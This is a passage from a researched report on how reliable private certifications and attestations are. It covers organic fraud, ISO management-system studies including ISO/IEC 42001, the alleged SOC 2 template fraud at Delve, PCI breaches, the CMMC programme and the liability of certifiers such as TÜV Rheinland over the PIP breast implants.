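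| Chinese juices, plant extracts and frozen vegetables, 2025 | USDA | Irregular import data |
| Pea protein at Long Beach | USDA and customs officers | A missing certificate for one shipment, a residue test for another |

In each of these cases, someone other than the certifier hired by the farm or exporter raised the first alarm. The cases are not a representative sample, because a certifier that refuses a dishonest farm makes no headlines. But they show that certifiers missed some very large frauds, and that before 2024 supervisors often learned of them from outsiders.

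### A rescued label or borrowed authority?

Public supervision spared shoppers from having to compare several definitions of "organic", and it stopped farms from escaping the rules by finding a label with weaker ones, as forest companies could. Supervisors can remove bad certifiers, and prosecutors can pursue dishonest sellers. The system has also corrected itself, though slowly, after its own inspector general exposed its faults.

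Critics argue that USDA's seal persuades people to trust inspections that are still mostly private and that the inspected farm pays for. A trusted seal also makes fraud more profitable, because buyers will pay more for food that carries it. Constant probably could not have sold so much grain at a premium if buyers had needed to judge his farm themselves. Growing organic sales do not refute this objection, because shoppers cannot tell by taste whether a farmer followed the rules.

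Both sides are right about different parts of the system. Public authority settled what "organic" means, which private labels had failed to do. It did much less, at least until 2024, to ensure that certifiers checked organic claims properly. The new import data seem to help, but nobody can yet say whether fraud has become rarer. USDA received 755 complaints in 2025, but a change in that number could reflect people's willingness to report as much as the amount of fraud. Its tests at ports target risky shipments, which is a sensible way to catch offenders but cannot show how much ordinary organic food is falsely labeled. To measure that, USDA would need to reinspect a random sample of farms, as the engineering colleges did with factories in Gujarat, and examine records and fields as well as residues.

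## Do ISO certificates show how a firm behaves?

The auditor of an ISO management system checks a firm against many rules that the firm wrote itself, whereas an organic certifier checks a farm against public rules about what the farmer may spray. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment, and ISO 45001, which replaced OHSAS 18001, safety at work. All of them require a firm to set goals, assign responsibility, keep records and correct mistakes, but they let the firm choose its level of performance. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It is too new for a good study of its effects, but researchers have spent two decades comparing firms that hold the older certificates with firms that don't.

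### What the auditor looks at

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the first stage of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a document review that usually takes a day or two. In the second stage, which typically lasts one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, watch them work and look for evidence that they follow the company's policies. If the auditors find a departure from the standard, the company must correct it before receiving the certificate.

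Because auditors check only a sample, they can miss faults. Suppose a company has 400 risk assessments on file, and staff produced 20 of them by copying an old form without assessing anything. An auditor who reads 20 files at random has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the copied ones.

Auditors do not test the product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Auditors also do not judge whether a firm's targets are ambitious. For example, two paint factories of the same size might set very different targets for toxic waste. The first produces 100 tonnes a year, aims to cut this by 1 per cent, and succeeds. The second produces 50 tonnes, aims to cut this to 30, and only gets down to 38. Because the second missed its target, its auditor will want to see that managers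 looked for the cause and changed their plans. Both factories can keep their certificates, but the first has the easier audit even though it still produces more than twice as much waste.

Certifiers don't dispute this. A speaker on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by the certifier LRQA, says a firm doesn't have to reach any particular level of safety to get an OHSAS 18001 certificate.

### Did the certificate change the firm?

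If certified firms have fewer accidents, the certificate may have made them safer, or safer firms may have been more likely to seek it. Economists call the first a treatment effect and the second selection. Some invented figures show how researchers try to separate them:

| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that obtained a certificate | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Uncertified firms that also started at 8 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
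| All uncertified firms | 12 | 11 | −1 |

To estimate the certificate's effect, a researcher can find uncertified firms that resembled the certified ones beforehand (matching), then compare how much each group changed (difference-in-differences). The effect is (6 − 8) − (7.5 − 8) = −1.5, or 1.5 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers. Someone who looked only at the "after" column would credit the certificate with preventing five, but the other 3.5 are due to selection.

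A customer looking for a safe supplier benefits as much if careful firms are more likely to get certified (selection) as if certification makes firms more careful (treatment). A legislature considering compulsory certificates should care only about treatment, because a certificate that every firm must have no longer identifies the careful ones.

Matching can account only for recorded differences between firms. If a new manager applies for the certificate and also replaces the most dangerous machines, the certificate's estimated effect will wrongly include the effect of the new machines.

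### Workplace injuries

The evidence that certification itself improves a firm's performance is strongest for safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought an OHSAS 18001 certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20 per cent. Cases in which the worker moved to another job or worked under restrictions fell by 24 per cent, so employers were not simply giving injured people lighter duties to avoid recording absences.

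The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*. Bureau Veritas says an association of certifiers supplied the certification records. BSI and Bureau Veritas have both publicised the result and have a commercial interest in it because they sell such certificates, but the injury data came from a government survey. A more serious concern is that employers report their own injuries, and a certificate could change how they report them as well as how safe their workplaces are.

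Newer evidence from Canada is similar, with exceptions. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, evaluated Ontario's Certificate of Recognition, which certifies firms' safety systems but is not an ISO standard. They matched 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones between 2009 and 2020. Injuries that kept people off work fell 28 per cent further in the certified firms (95 per cent confidence interval: 16 to 37 per cent), and high-impact injuries fell 20 per cent further. Injuries that involved no time off work fell no further than in uncertified firms. The certificate had no effect in small firms or outside construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that unmeasured selection may explain some of the effect within construction.

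Earlier studies of the same kind of certificate in British Columbia and Alberta found 12 to 14 per cent greater reductions in injury rates, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). A firm needs 80 per cent on the audit to pass, and injury rates differed clearly between firms that only just passed and firms that scored 96 per cent or more. Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* reports that six of the audit's 14 parts, including hazard assessment, training and inspections, accounted for most of the difference. Both groups hold the same certificate, so a customer who sees only the certificate misses some of the most useful information the auditor collected.

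Not every comparison finds a benefit. Injury rates at six Iranian companies were no lower in the years when the companies held an OHSAS 18001 certificate, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Certificates for something other than safety seem to improve safety less than safety certificates do. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 matched companies in California, some of which adopted ISO 9001. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates declined only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. Ambition may explain part of the business results, because a firm that expects to win large customers has more reason to seek the certificate those customers ask for.

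### Pollution

The two best-known American studies of ISO 14001 seem to disagree. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) examined 3,709 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 held the certificate by the end of 2001. It measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with air-pollution law. Regulators usually classify a facility as out of compliance only after a warning and several further steps, so the status indicates a fairly serious problem. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by about 7 per cent of the year, or 25 days. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others did.

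The estimate of 25 days depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. The simple averages in the paper are 11.4 per cent of the time for certified facilities and about 12.5 per cent for the rest, which is a difference of only four days a year. (The paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for the whole sample, which does not fit.)

To allow for selection, Potoski and Prakash first predicted which facilities would seek a certificate, and then estimated compliance while allowing for unmeasured traits that might affect both. This works best with a variable that influences the decision to certify but does not directly affect compliance. They chose the facility's past emissions, because they reasoned that air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, not the quantity emitted. But past emissions may be linked to compliance, since a plant with more pollution to control may have more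 equipment that can break down. The result did not depend on using past emissions, but without them the method relies on an assumption about how the unmeasured traits are distributed, which is hard to check.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, distinguished having an environmental management system from having a certificate for it, which most studies had combined. They studied 7,899 American factories between 1995 and 2001. They judged a factory's performance by comparing its toxic waste with what its size and industry would predict. They inferred that a factory had a working system if it told the government that internal audits, staff teams or a formal suggestion scheme had led it to change its production.

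- Certified factories were more likely to have a working system.
- Factories with a working system improved in the following year.
- Certification had no significant effect of its own on improvement.
- Certified factories performed worse than others in their industry.

The last result contradicts what many members of the ISO committee behind the standard said when they testified to Congress in 1996, which was that the standard would identify the companies with the best environmental performance. King and colleagues suggest that factories with poor records had more need of a management system, and more need to show customers that they were trying. Potoski and Prakash similarly found that facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time were nearly twice as likely to seek a certificate as those that had always or never complied.

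Both studies can be right. If a factory builds its management system to earn the certificate, Potoski and Prakash would credit the improvement to certification, while King and colleagues would credit it to the system. The factories had also held their certificates for only a few years, and King and colleagues caution that a small effect might not have shown up yet.

So certificates can attract either better or worse firms than average. OHSAS 18001 attracted safer workplaces, while ISO 14001 attracted dirtier factories. TRUSTe's privacy seal also attracted worse applicants than average, which was bad for anyone who trusted it. Attracting weak firms may be a success for a standard meant to improve them, since they have the most room for improvement. King and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for one certificate to both improve weak firms and identify strong ones. If weak firms gain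 the most from adopting the procedures, many of them will apply, and buyers can't treat the certificate as a sign of a strong firm.

### Certificates for show

A firm can also obtain the certificate and change little, which researchers call symbolic compliance. King and colleagues found a hint of this among suppliers to car manufacturers, after Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced that they would favour suppliers with ISO 14001 certificates. These suppliers were much more likely than other factories to get certified, but the researchers found no evidence that they were more likely to have a working system. The car companies could see a certificate much more easily than what happened inside the factory.

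Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that the firms chose how thoroughly to comply based on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. If that is generally true, a customer who accepts the certificate and asks nothing further encourages suppliers to do the minimum.

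Facilities that implement ISO 14001 well have better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that implement it badly do not. When researchers group the two together, the difference between certified and uncertified facilities is no longer significant. Both kinds hold the same certificate, so a buyer can't use it to tell them apart.

### What the certificate covers

Every ISO certificate has a scope, meaning the sites, services or activities that the auditors examined. The firm proposes this scope. For ISO/IEC 42001, it can be a single department of a larger organisation, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

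Amazon's cloud business shows how this can mislead a customer who stops reading at the word "certified". The four services on its 2024 certificate were Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, as Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* notes. Suppose that a hospital was then using three Amazon services:

1. It used Transcribe to turn recorded consultations into text. The certificate covered this service.
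2. It used Rekognition, which analyses images, to identify visitors. Rekognition was not among the four, so the certificate told the hospital nothing about it.
3. It used Bedrock to run another company's language model. The certificate covered Amazon's management of Bedrock, but not how the other company had trained the model.

Amazon openly named the four services. The risk is that someone later shortens the announcement to "Amazon is ISO 42001 certified" in a sales pitch or on a purchasing form.

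A frontier developer could do the same thing on a larger scale by certifying the department that sells access to its models and leaving out the teams that train them or use unreleased ones internally. Those teams handle many of the risks that worry legislators most. A narrow scope can be sensible for a first audit, but the customer should ask for the certificate and compare its scope with what the customer is buying. The customer should also ask which of the standard's listed controls the developer has left out. The standard allows omissions if the developer records its reasons.

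### How much does accreditation add?

There seem to be no published figures on how often accreditors withdraw accreditation from certifiers of management systems. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, since it might mean that certifiers are good or that accreditors don't want to lose the fees. In organic farming, by contrast, the European Commission's removal of certifiers in India is public.

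Firms can also buy ISO certificates from bodies that have no accreditation. Nobody appears to have counted these certificates or tested whether their holders behave worse, so a firm's customers have to check each one.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be difficult for the public to check. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reported that the world's first accreditation for the standard was missing from the national register of the accreditor that granted it. The paper also found that the only public document matching the standard's contents with another set of requirements used a draft instead of the published version, and that none of its 281 matches involved the controls that auditors examine.

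Dates matter too, because Amazon and Anthropic both announced their certificates before the international rules for auditors of AI management appeared.

### What a developer's certificate can support

The older studies suggest which statements about an AI developer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could justify:

| Claim about the developer | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| It has procedures for assessing AI risks, and staff generally follow them | Yes, within the scope and as far as a sample can show |
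| It has a process for handling incidents and correcting faults | Yes, with the same limits |
| It manages AI better than an uncertified competitor | Not by itself, since selection can run either way |
| It obeys the laws that apply to it | No |
| Its own limits on risk are strict enough | No |
| Its latest model is safe to release | No |

BSI, which sells the certificate, tells customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. Aguardic, a software vendor, says a company can meet the standard with written procedures that people follow, without software that automatically blocks harmful answers.

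Researchers will find it hard to tell whether certified developers cause less harm. They could study ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 because American agencies had for years collected figures on toxic waste and injuries from thousands of certified and uncertified workplaces. No agency has a comparable record of the harm caused by each company's AI. There are also few certified firms to study. In January 2026 the consultancy BCG said it was among the first 100 organisations worldwide to be certified, according to Bright Defense, and only a few certified organisations are frontier developers.

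Defenders of process certificates can use this lack of data to support their case. Even if nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, an auditor can check whether someone is responsible for that question, whether staff run the required tests, and whether they record what goes wrong. Those records would also help measure outcomes later. King and colleagues make a related case for ISO 14001. Many factories had good environmental systems before the standard existed but had no credible way to show this to distant customers. The certificate gave those customers accurate information, even if the audit itself improved nothing.

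This is a good reason to certify procedures, provided that the procedures work. Researchers could check this in factories, and they found that those whose audits and staff suggestions led to changes in production went on to produce less waste. Nobody has yet been able to run the same check on a frontier developer's risk assessments. A developer could follow its procedures for years before anyone discovered that the procedures had missed a serious danger.

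## How reliable are cybersecurity attestations?

Auditors and their critics have more evidence in cybersecurity than in AI management, because criminals constantly test companies' defences and many breaches become public. Cybersecurity also has a private report, SOC 2, that software companies struggle to sell without. A start-up without one may lose a sale however good its security.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

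A SOC 2 report concerns a company that handles other firms' data, such as a cloud or payroll provider. It has four main parts:

1. an independent accountant's opinion
2. a signed statement by the company's management that its claims are accurate
3. management's description of the system
4. a list of the company's security measures, called controls, with the accountant's tests and results for each

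The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the Trust Services Criteria, which set out what the controls should achieve. They cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and correctly). The company chooses which of these its report covers, though nearly all reports include security, and designs its own controls. Two companies with SOC 2 reports may therefore have undergone quite different examinations.

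In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type II report, the accountant might pick 25 people who left during the period and find that two kept their access for two weeks. The report will list both exceptions, but the accountant may still give a clean opinion, for example if another control would have stopped those two people from reaching customers' data. If the failures are serious enough, the accountant qualifies the opinion or gives an adverse one.

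In the *Journal of Accountancy* article "The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know," AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says that a SOC 2 report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial accounts. She stresses that it is not a certification.

State law reserves this work for licensed accountants. New York's definition of "attest" services, reproduced by the New York State Education Department (2026), requires independence. State boards can take away an accountant's licence. The AICPA cannot, but it writes the professional standards and runs a peer review programme in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work, normally every three years. Peer reviewers do for accountants roughly what an accreditor does for certifiers, except that the firm under review selects its own reviewer. The AICPA (2026) advises firms on what to ask candidate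 reviewers.

### Why buyers treat an opinion as a pass mark

A large company may have hundreds of software suppliers and check only whether each has a SOC 2 report. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes purchasing teams that demand the report and move on once they have it. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he has an interest in buyers checking more. But sellers have noticed the same habit. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous group of customers of the compliance start-up Delve, reported in *Delve* that quite a few large buyers never looked at the report, while stricter ones asked for the evidence behind it.

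A buyer who opens the report may find that it covers a different product, leaves out the company that hosts the data, or depends on the buyer running certain controls itself. The report may also list exceptions found in testing, even if the auditor's overall opinion is clean. Finding these problems takes time and expertise, and an employee who has a report on file can defend the purchase if something goes wrong later.

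When buyers only want to know whether a report exists, sellers have a reason to get the cheapest one. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for SOC 2. Their tools can collect evidence automatically, which accountants welcome. But some vendors promise "compliance", a word SOC 2 examiners never use, within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. Many vendors also refer their customers to accounting firms.

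These referrals can undermine an accountant's independence even when no single client matters much. An accountant whose hundred clients all came from one vendor depends on that vendor about as heavily as if it were the only client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists other terms in vendors' contracts that may threaten independence, such as letting the vendor set the examination fee, imposing a fixed deadline or charging the accountant for access to evidence. The AICPA's code may prohibit advertisements that guarantee a "clean audit".

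### The Delve affair

Two former MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It sold software that was supposed to use AI to prepare companies for SOC 2, ISO 27001 (an information security standard) and other requirements. It joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and later raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, saying that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik, the chief executive, confirmed to customers that human error had exposed a document linking to "draft audit reports". He called the other claims false and assured them that their reports were valid. DeepDelver published its analysis of the leaked files on 19 March 2026.

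DeepDelver searched 494 draft SOC 2 reports for particular sentences and found one stock sentence, about software that scans staff devices, in 493 of them. Many accounts of the affair, including Chio's, repeat the broader claim that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. The search doesn't support that claim, because reports that share a sentence can still differ elsewhere. Honest auditors use templates too, but DeepDelver alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a staff chart, and that everything else came from Delve's template.

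Templates are a weaker explanation for the test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls because no relevant event had occurred. For three of these controls, the drafts reported that no company had suffered a security incident, significantly changed its key staff or lost a customer. The fourth control was about having cyber insurance, but the conclusion beside it was that there had been no cyber incidents. The drafts were also missing the same word. If each company independently had a 99 per cent chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be less than two in a million.

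DeepDelver says that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its system. The group also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and let them publish web pages listing security measures before they had done any work. One of its members says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when a customer threatened to go elsewhere, and included ISO 27001 and a test by hired hackers.

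Delve answered that it is not an auditor. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), it said, "We have never signed an audit report," and explained that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. This does not answer the main allegation, which is that Delve wrote the conclusions and auditors signed them. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve also attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik later apologised to customers, said that Delve "fell short" of its own standard while growing quickly, and announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network. He did not admit fabricating anything.

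| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Delve exposed links to many customers' draft reports | Established; Delve's chief executive confirmed it |
| The drafts shared much of their wording | Supported by the leaked files; Delve attributes it to standard templates |
| Drafts contained auditors' conclusions before the auditors had seen evidence | Alleged by DeepDelver |
| Delve supplied false evidence, such as board minutes | Alleged by DeepDelver; Delve denies wrongdoing |
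| Auditors signed reports without doing the work | Alleged by DeepDelver; the drafts alone cannot prove it |

An investigator would need the signed reports and the auditors' working papers to settle the last claim. DeepDelver says that over 99 per cent of Delve's recent customers used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. At least one Delve customer, Scape, did use Accorp. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, Scape reassured its users that Accorp had passed through the AICPA's peer review programme, and announced a new independent review.

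Y Combinator parted ways with Delve and removed it from its directory, as Infinity Compliance and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported. By 4 April, neither the AICPA nor any government agency had begun formal action, according to the website Analytics Drift. The leak also included 81 ISO 27001 forms, but no accreditor appears to have announced any action over them.

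The AICPA's main response was to tighten peer review generally. In May 2026 it told reviewers that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers should ask whether the firm finishes its work implausibly fast and how it uses vendors' software. If they see warning signs, they may compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm that fails may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its completed work. The AICPA also planned to start contacting review team leaders in June, before they choose files.

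### Why did an anonymous group speak up first?

Several people in the chain could have noticed copied reports, but most saw only one or had little reason to complain.

Delve's customers saw the ready-made evidence, but they needed the report to win business. One of DeepDelver's members admits that when Delve's software gave a buyer false answers about their company's security, "we kept our mouths shut." Buyers saw the finished report but normally had nothing to compare it with, because SOC 2 reports are shared confidentially with selected readers. An auditor who signed hundreds of them could easily have compared them, but reporting any problems would have exposed its own work.

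A peer reviewer could open any of a firm's files, but a copied report may look competent until someone compares it with another. The AICPA's new guidance addresses this, though comparing five files will not expose every case. If 40 per cent of a firm's reports were copies, a reviewer who drew five at random would have about a 66 per cent chance of getting at least two copies to compare. If 10 per cent were copies, the chance would be about 8 per cent.

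The leak put hundreds of drafts in one place, so customers could compare them, which neither buyers nor peer reviewers had been in a position to do. Part of the evidence had been public all along. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* notes that DeepDelver compared 322 of the security pages that Delve's customers had published and found the same set of controls on 321. Any buyer could have made this comparison, but none was responsible for making it.

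People in the industry already suspected similar problems. In February 2026, six weeks before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien of the auditing firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that with some firms "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the logo differs. He did not name Delve, and Schellman competes with cheap auditors. Complaints from competitors are easy to dismiss, which may help explain why leaked files had more effect than professionals' warnings.

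### Breaches at companies that had passed

The Delve allegations concern audits that may never have happened. Companies have also suffered huge breaches soon after a genuine assessor passed them, notably under PCI DSS, the security standard that card networks impose by contract.

In April 2008 the assessor Trustwave found that Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, complied with PCI DSS. Hackers had already entered Heartland's network through a website, and they later reached the part that handled payments and stole the details of about 130 million cards. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors had given the company false reassurance. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms and maintained that no company breached so far had been compliant at the time. In 2018 two of Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave for the $30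 million they had paid out, but Trustwave denied responsibility.

The retailer Target passed its security assessment in September 2013. Two months later, hackers entered its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. Two banks sued Target and the security company Trustwave, alleging that Trustwave had missed weaknesses in Target's systems. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave, and the banks soon dropped their case.

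Visa's defence of the standard is hard to test. PCI DSS contains more than 200 detailed requirements, and investigators who search a breached network will usually find that it violated at least one. They rarely search as hard at companies that have not been breached. Verizon, which sells both PCI assessments and breach investigations, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. The companies that lapse evidently include many that have not been breached. Even a correct assessment can therefore give customers little protection six months later.

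### CMMC: a private accreditor with public force

The US Defense Department first relied on contractors to assess themselves. From the end of 2017, contractors with sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the federal standards agency. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how wrong a self-assessment could be. In January 2021 it scored itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed the company, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

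The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor. The department sets the requirements. A private non-profit, the Cyber AB, authorises and accredits the assessment companies, and each contractor chooses and pays one of them. A contractor without the required status cannot win the contract. Among American schemes in security or AI, CMMC comes closest to having a private accreditor backed by state power. Because a federal rule gives the Cyber AB its role, it is more a delegate of the government than a de facto regulator.

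The Cyber AB was called the CMMC Accreditation Body in 2020, its first year, when it advertised partnerships on its website for up to $500,000, the price of the "diamond" level. Companies could have bought prominence from the body that would decide whether they were fit to work in the new market. After protests, it withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another director left the board.

The department has since imposed stricter conditions. Under a rule in force since December 2024, the Cyber AB must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, and enforce a policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone who advised a contractor on preparing for CMMC must wait three years before helping to assess it. Government assessors examine the assessment companies' own security. They can also re-examine a contractor, and their result overrides the private one. But a contractor that disputes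 a private assessor's finding can appeal only as far as the Cyber AB.

Stricter rules have not guaranteed careful supervision. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department lacked an adequate process to ensure that assessment companies met every requirement before they were authorised.

CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly as self-assessments. Under the contract rule, the department begins to require outside certificates for many contracts in the second phase, which starts on 10 November 2026. Government assessments for the most sensitive work follow a year later, and the requirements apply in full from November 2028.

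A shortage of assessors may become the main problem. The department estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need an outside certificate, which lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete some 25,500 assessments a year. Fewer than 100 companies were authorised when the first phase began, and even with 100, each would have to finish about one assessment every working day. With such a shortage, an accreditor will find it hard to expel a careless assessor, for the same reason that Medicare would struggle to dismiss the Joint Commission. The department also estimated that certification would cost a small contractor roughly $105,000 over three years.

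### Do attested companies suffer fewer breaches?

There seems to be no published study that compares breaches at similar companies with and without SOC 2 reports. The best evidence on a related attestation comes from American hospitals. Medicare paid hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic records, which included protecting patients' data. In *MIS Quarterly* in 2018, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed:

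- Breaches by outsiders fell at first, but there was no further improvement the following year.
- Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later.
- Malicious breaches by staff showed no link with attestation.

These results suggest that preparing for an attestation can improve security, though unevenly. But the hospitals attested to their own security, so the study cannot show what an outside auditor adds. Hospitals that monitor security more closely may also discover more accidents, which would make their record look worse.

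The more impressive figures come from organisations that promote the certifications. HITRUST, which runs a security certification used mainly in health care, reported that 99.4 per cent of certified environments had no breach in 2024, but gave no comparable figure for similar organisations without a certificate. The British government, which owns the Cyber Essentials scheme, cites insurance data in which certified organisations made 92 per cent fewer claims. That would be a very large effect if certification caused it, but the headline figure does not separate the effect of certification from existing differences between organisations that get certified and those that don't.

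Insurers' data can be more informative when they cover particular controls. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that systematically "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were five to six times less likely to suffer an incident. Marsh earns money from cyber insurance, and the answers came from the clients themselves. Still, the finding suggests that a buyer would learn more from the control tests in a SOC 2 report than from the auditor's overall opinion.

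### Examining AI without an agreed baseline

An accountant can already include an AI product in a SOC 2 examination. KPMG says that AI may affect the risk assessment, the controls and the system description, and that auditors must decide when it is relevant. The current SOC 2 criteria do not specify how well an AI system must perform.

Suppose two companies sell customer-service chatbots. One requires its engineers to attack each new version with 500 hostile prompts and block its release if more than five succeed. The other requires a manager to review changes to the chatbot every quarter. Both can receive a clean opinion if each company follows its own rule and the accountant finds that the rule meets the general criteria. A customer who sees only the opinions will not know that one chatbot has faced much tougher tests.

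The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned training data and automated decisions, and it also covers telling people when AI has produced an output. Points of focus help companies and auditors apply the criteria, but they are not a checklist that every company must satisfy, so they will not set a maximum success rate for hostile prompts. The AICPA is also consulting on how companies should describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

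Comments on the October draft close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Until then, buyers can ask for outside tests of an AI agent alongside SOC 2 through the combined offering with AIUC-1 that Bramwell reported.

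## What can courts do about a private verifier that errs or oversteps?

The banks that sued Trustwave after the Target breach were not its clients. Most people harmed by a bad certificate are in the same position, because a certifier contracts with the firm it judges. Courts have to decide whether these outsiders can sue. Courts also hear complaints from the judged firms. Some firms object to a particular refusal, and others object to a private body having such power at all.

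### Who can sue over a bad certificate?

A certifier's client can sue under their contract, but clients seldom complain about a certificate they wanted, and the contract often caps what the certifier must pay. Anyone else normally has to prove that the certifier owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them), that it was careless, and that this caused their loss.

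Judges are reluctant to find that a verifier owes a duty of care to third parties whose loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a balance sheet that accountants had certified for an insolvent rubber importer. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because it feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An accountant who charges one client a modest fee cannot easily price the risk that every reader of the report might sue. Courts have since made exceptions where the verifier knew who would rely on its work and why. In 2014 an Australian appeal court held S&P liable to local councils that had lost most of their money on complex securities with its top rating. Verifiers try to avoid such liability by limiting who may rely on their reports, as accountants do with SOC 2 reports.

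Courts have treated physical injury differently from the loss of money or property. In 1995 Britain's highest court held that a surveyor who let a cracked ship sail owed no duty to the owners of the cargo that sank with it. But three years later the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. In California, a court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal the shoes carried. By this reasoning, a person injured because a verifier missed a fault in an AI system should have a better claim than an investor who lost money.

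### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone. EU law put breast implants in the highest risk class, so PIP needed the approval of a notified body, and it chose and paid TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design file and quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, it made eight announced visits to the factory but never tested the implants or inspected the company's business records. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP became insolvent, and many patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

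One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. A court in Frankenthal found in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty, and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS's *PIP case*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's top court what the rules required of a notified body. That court gave three answers in February 2017:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reported.
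- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out.
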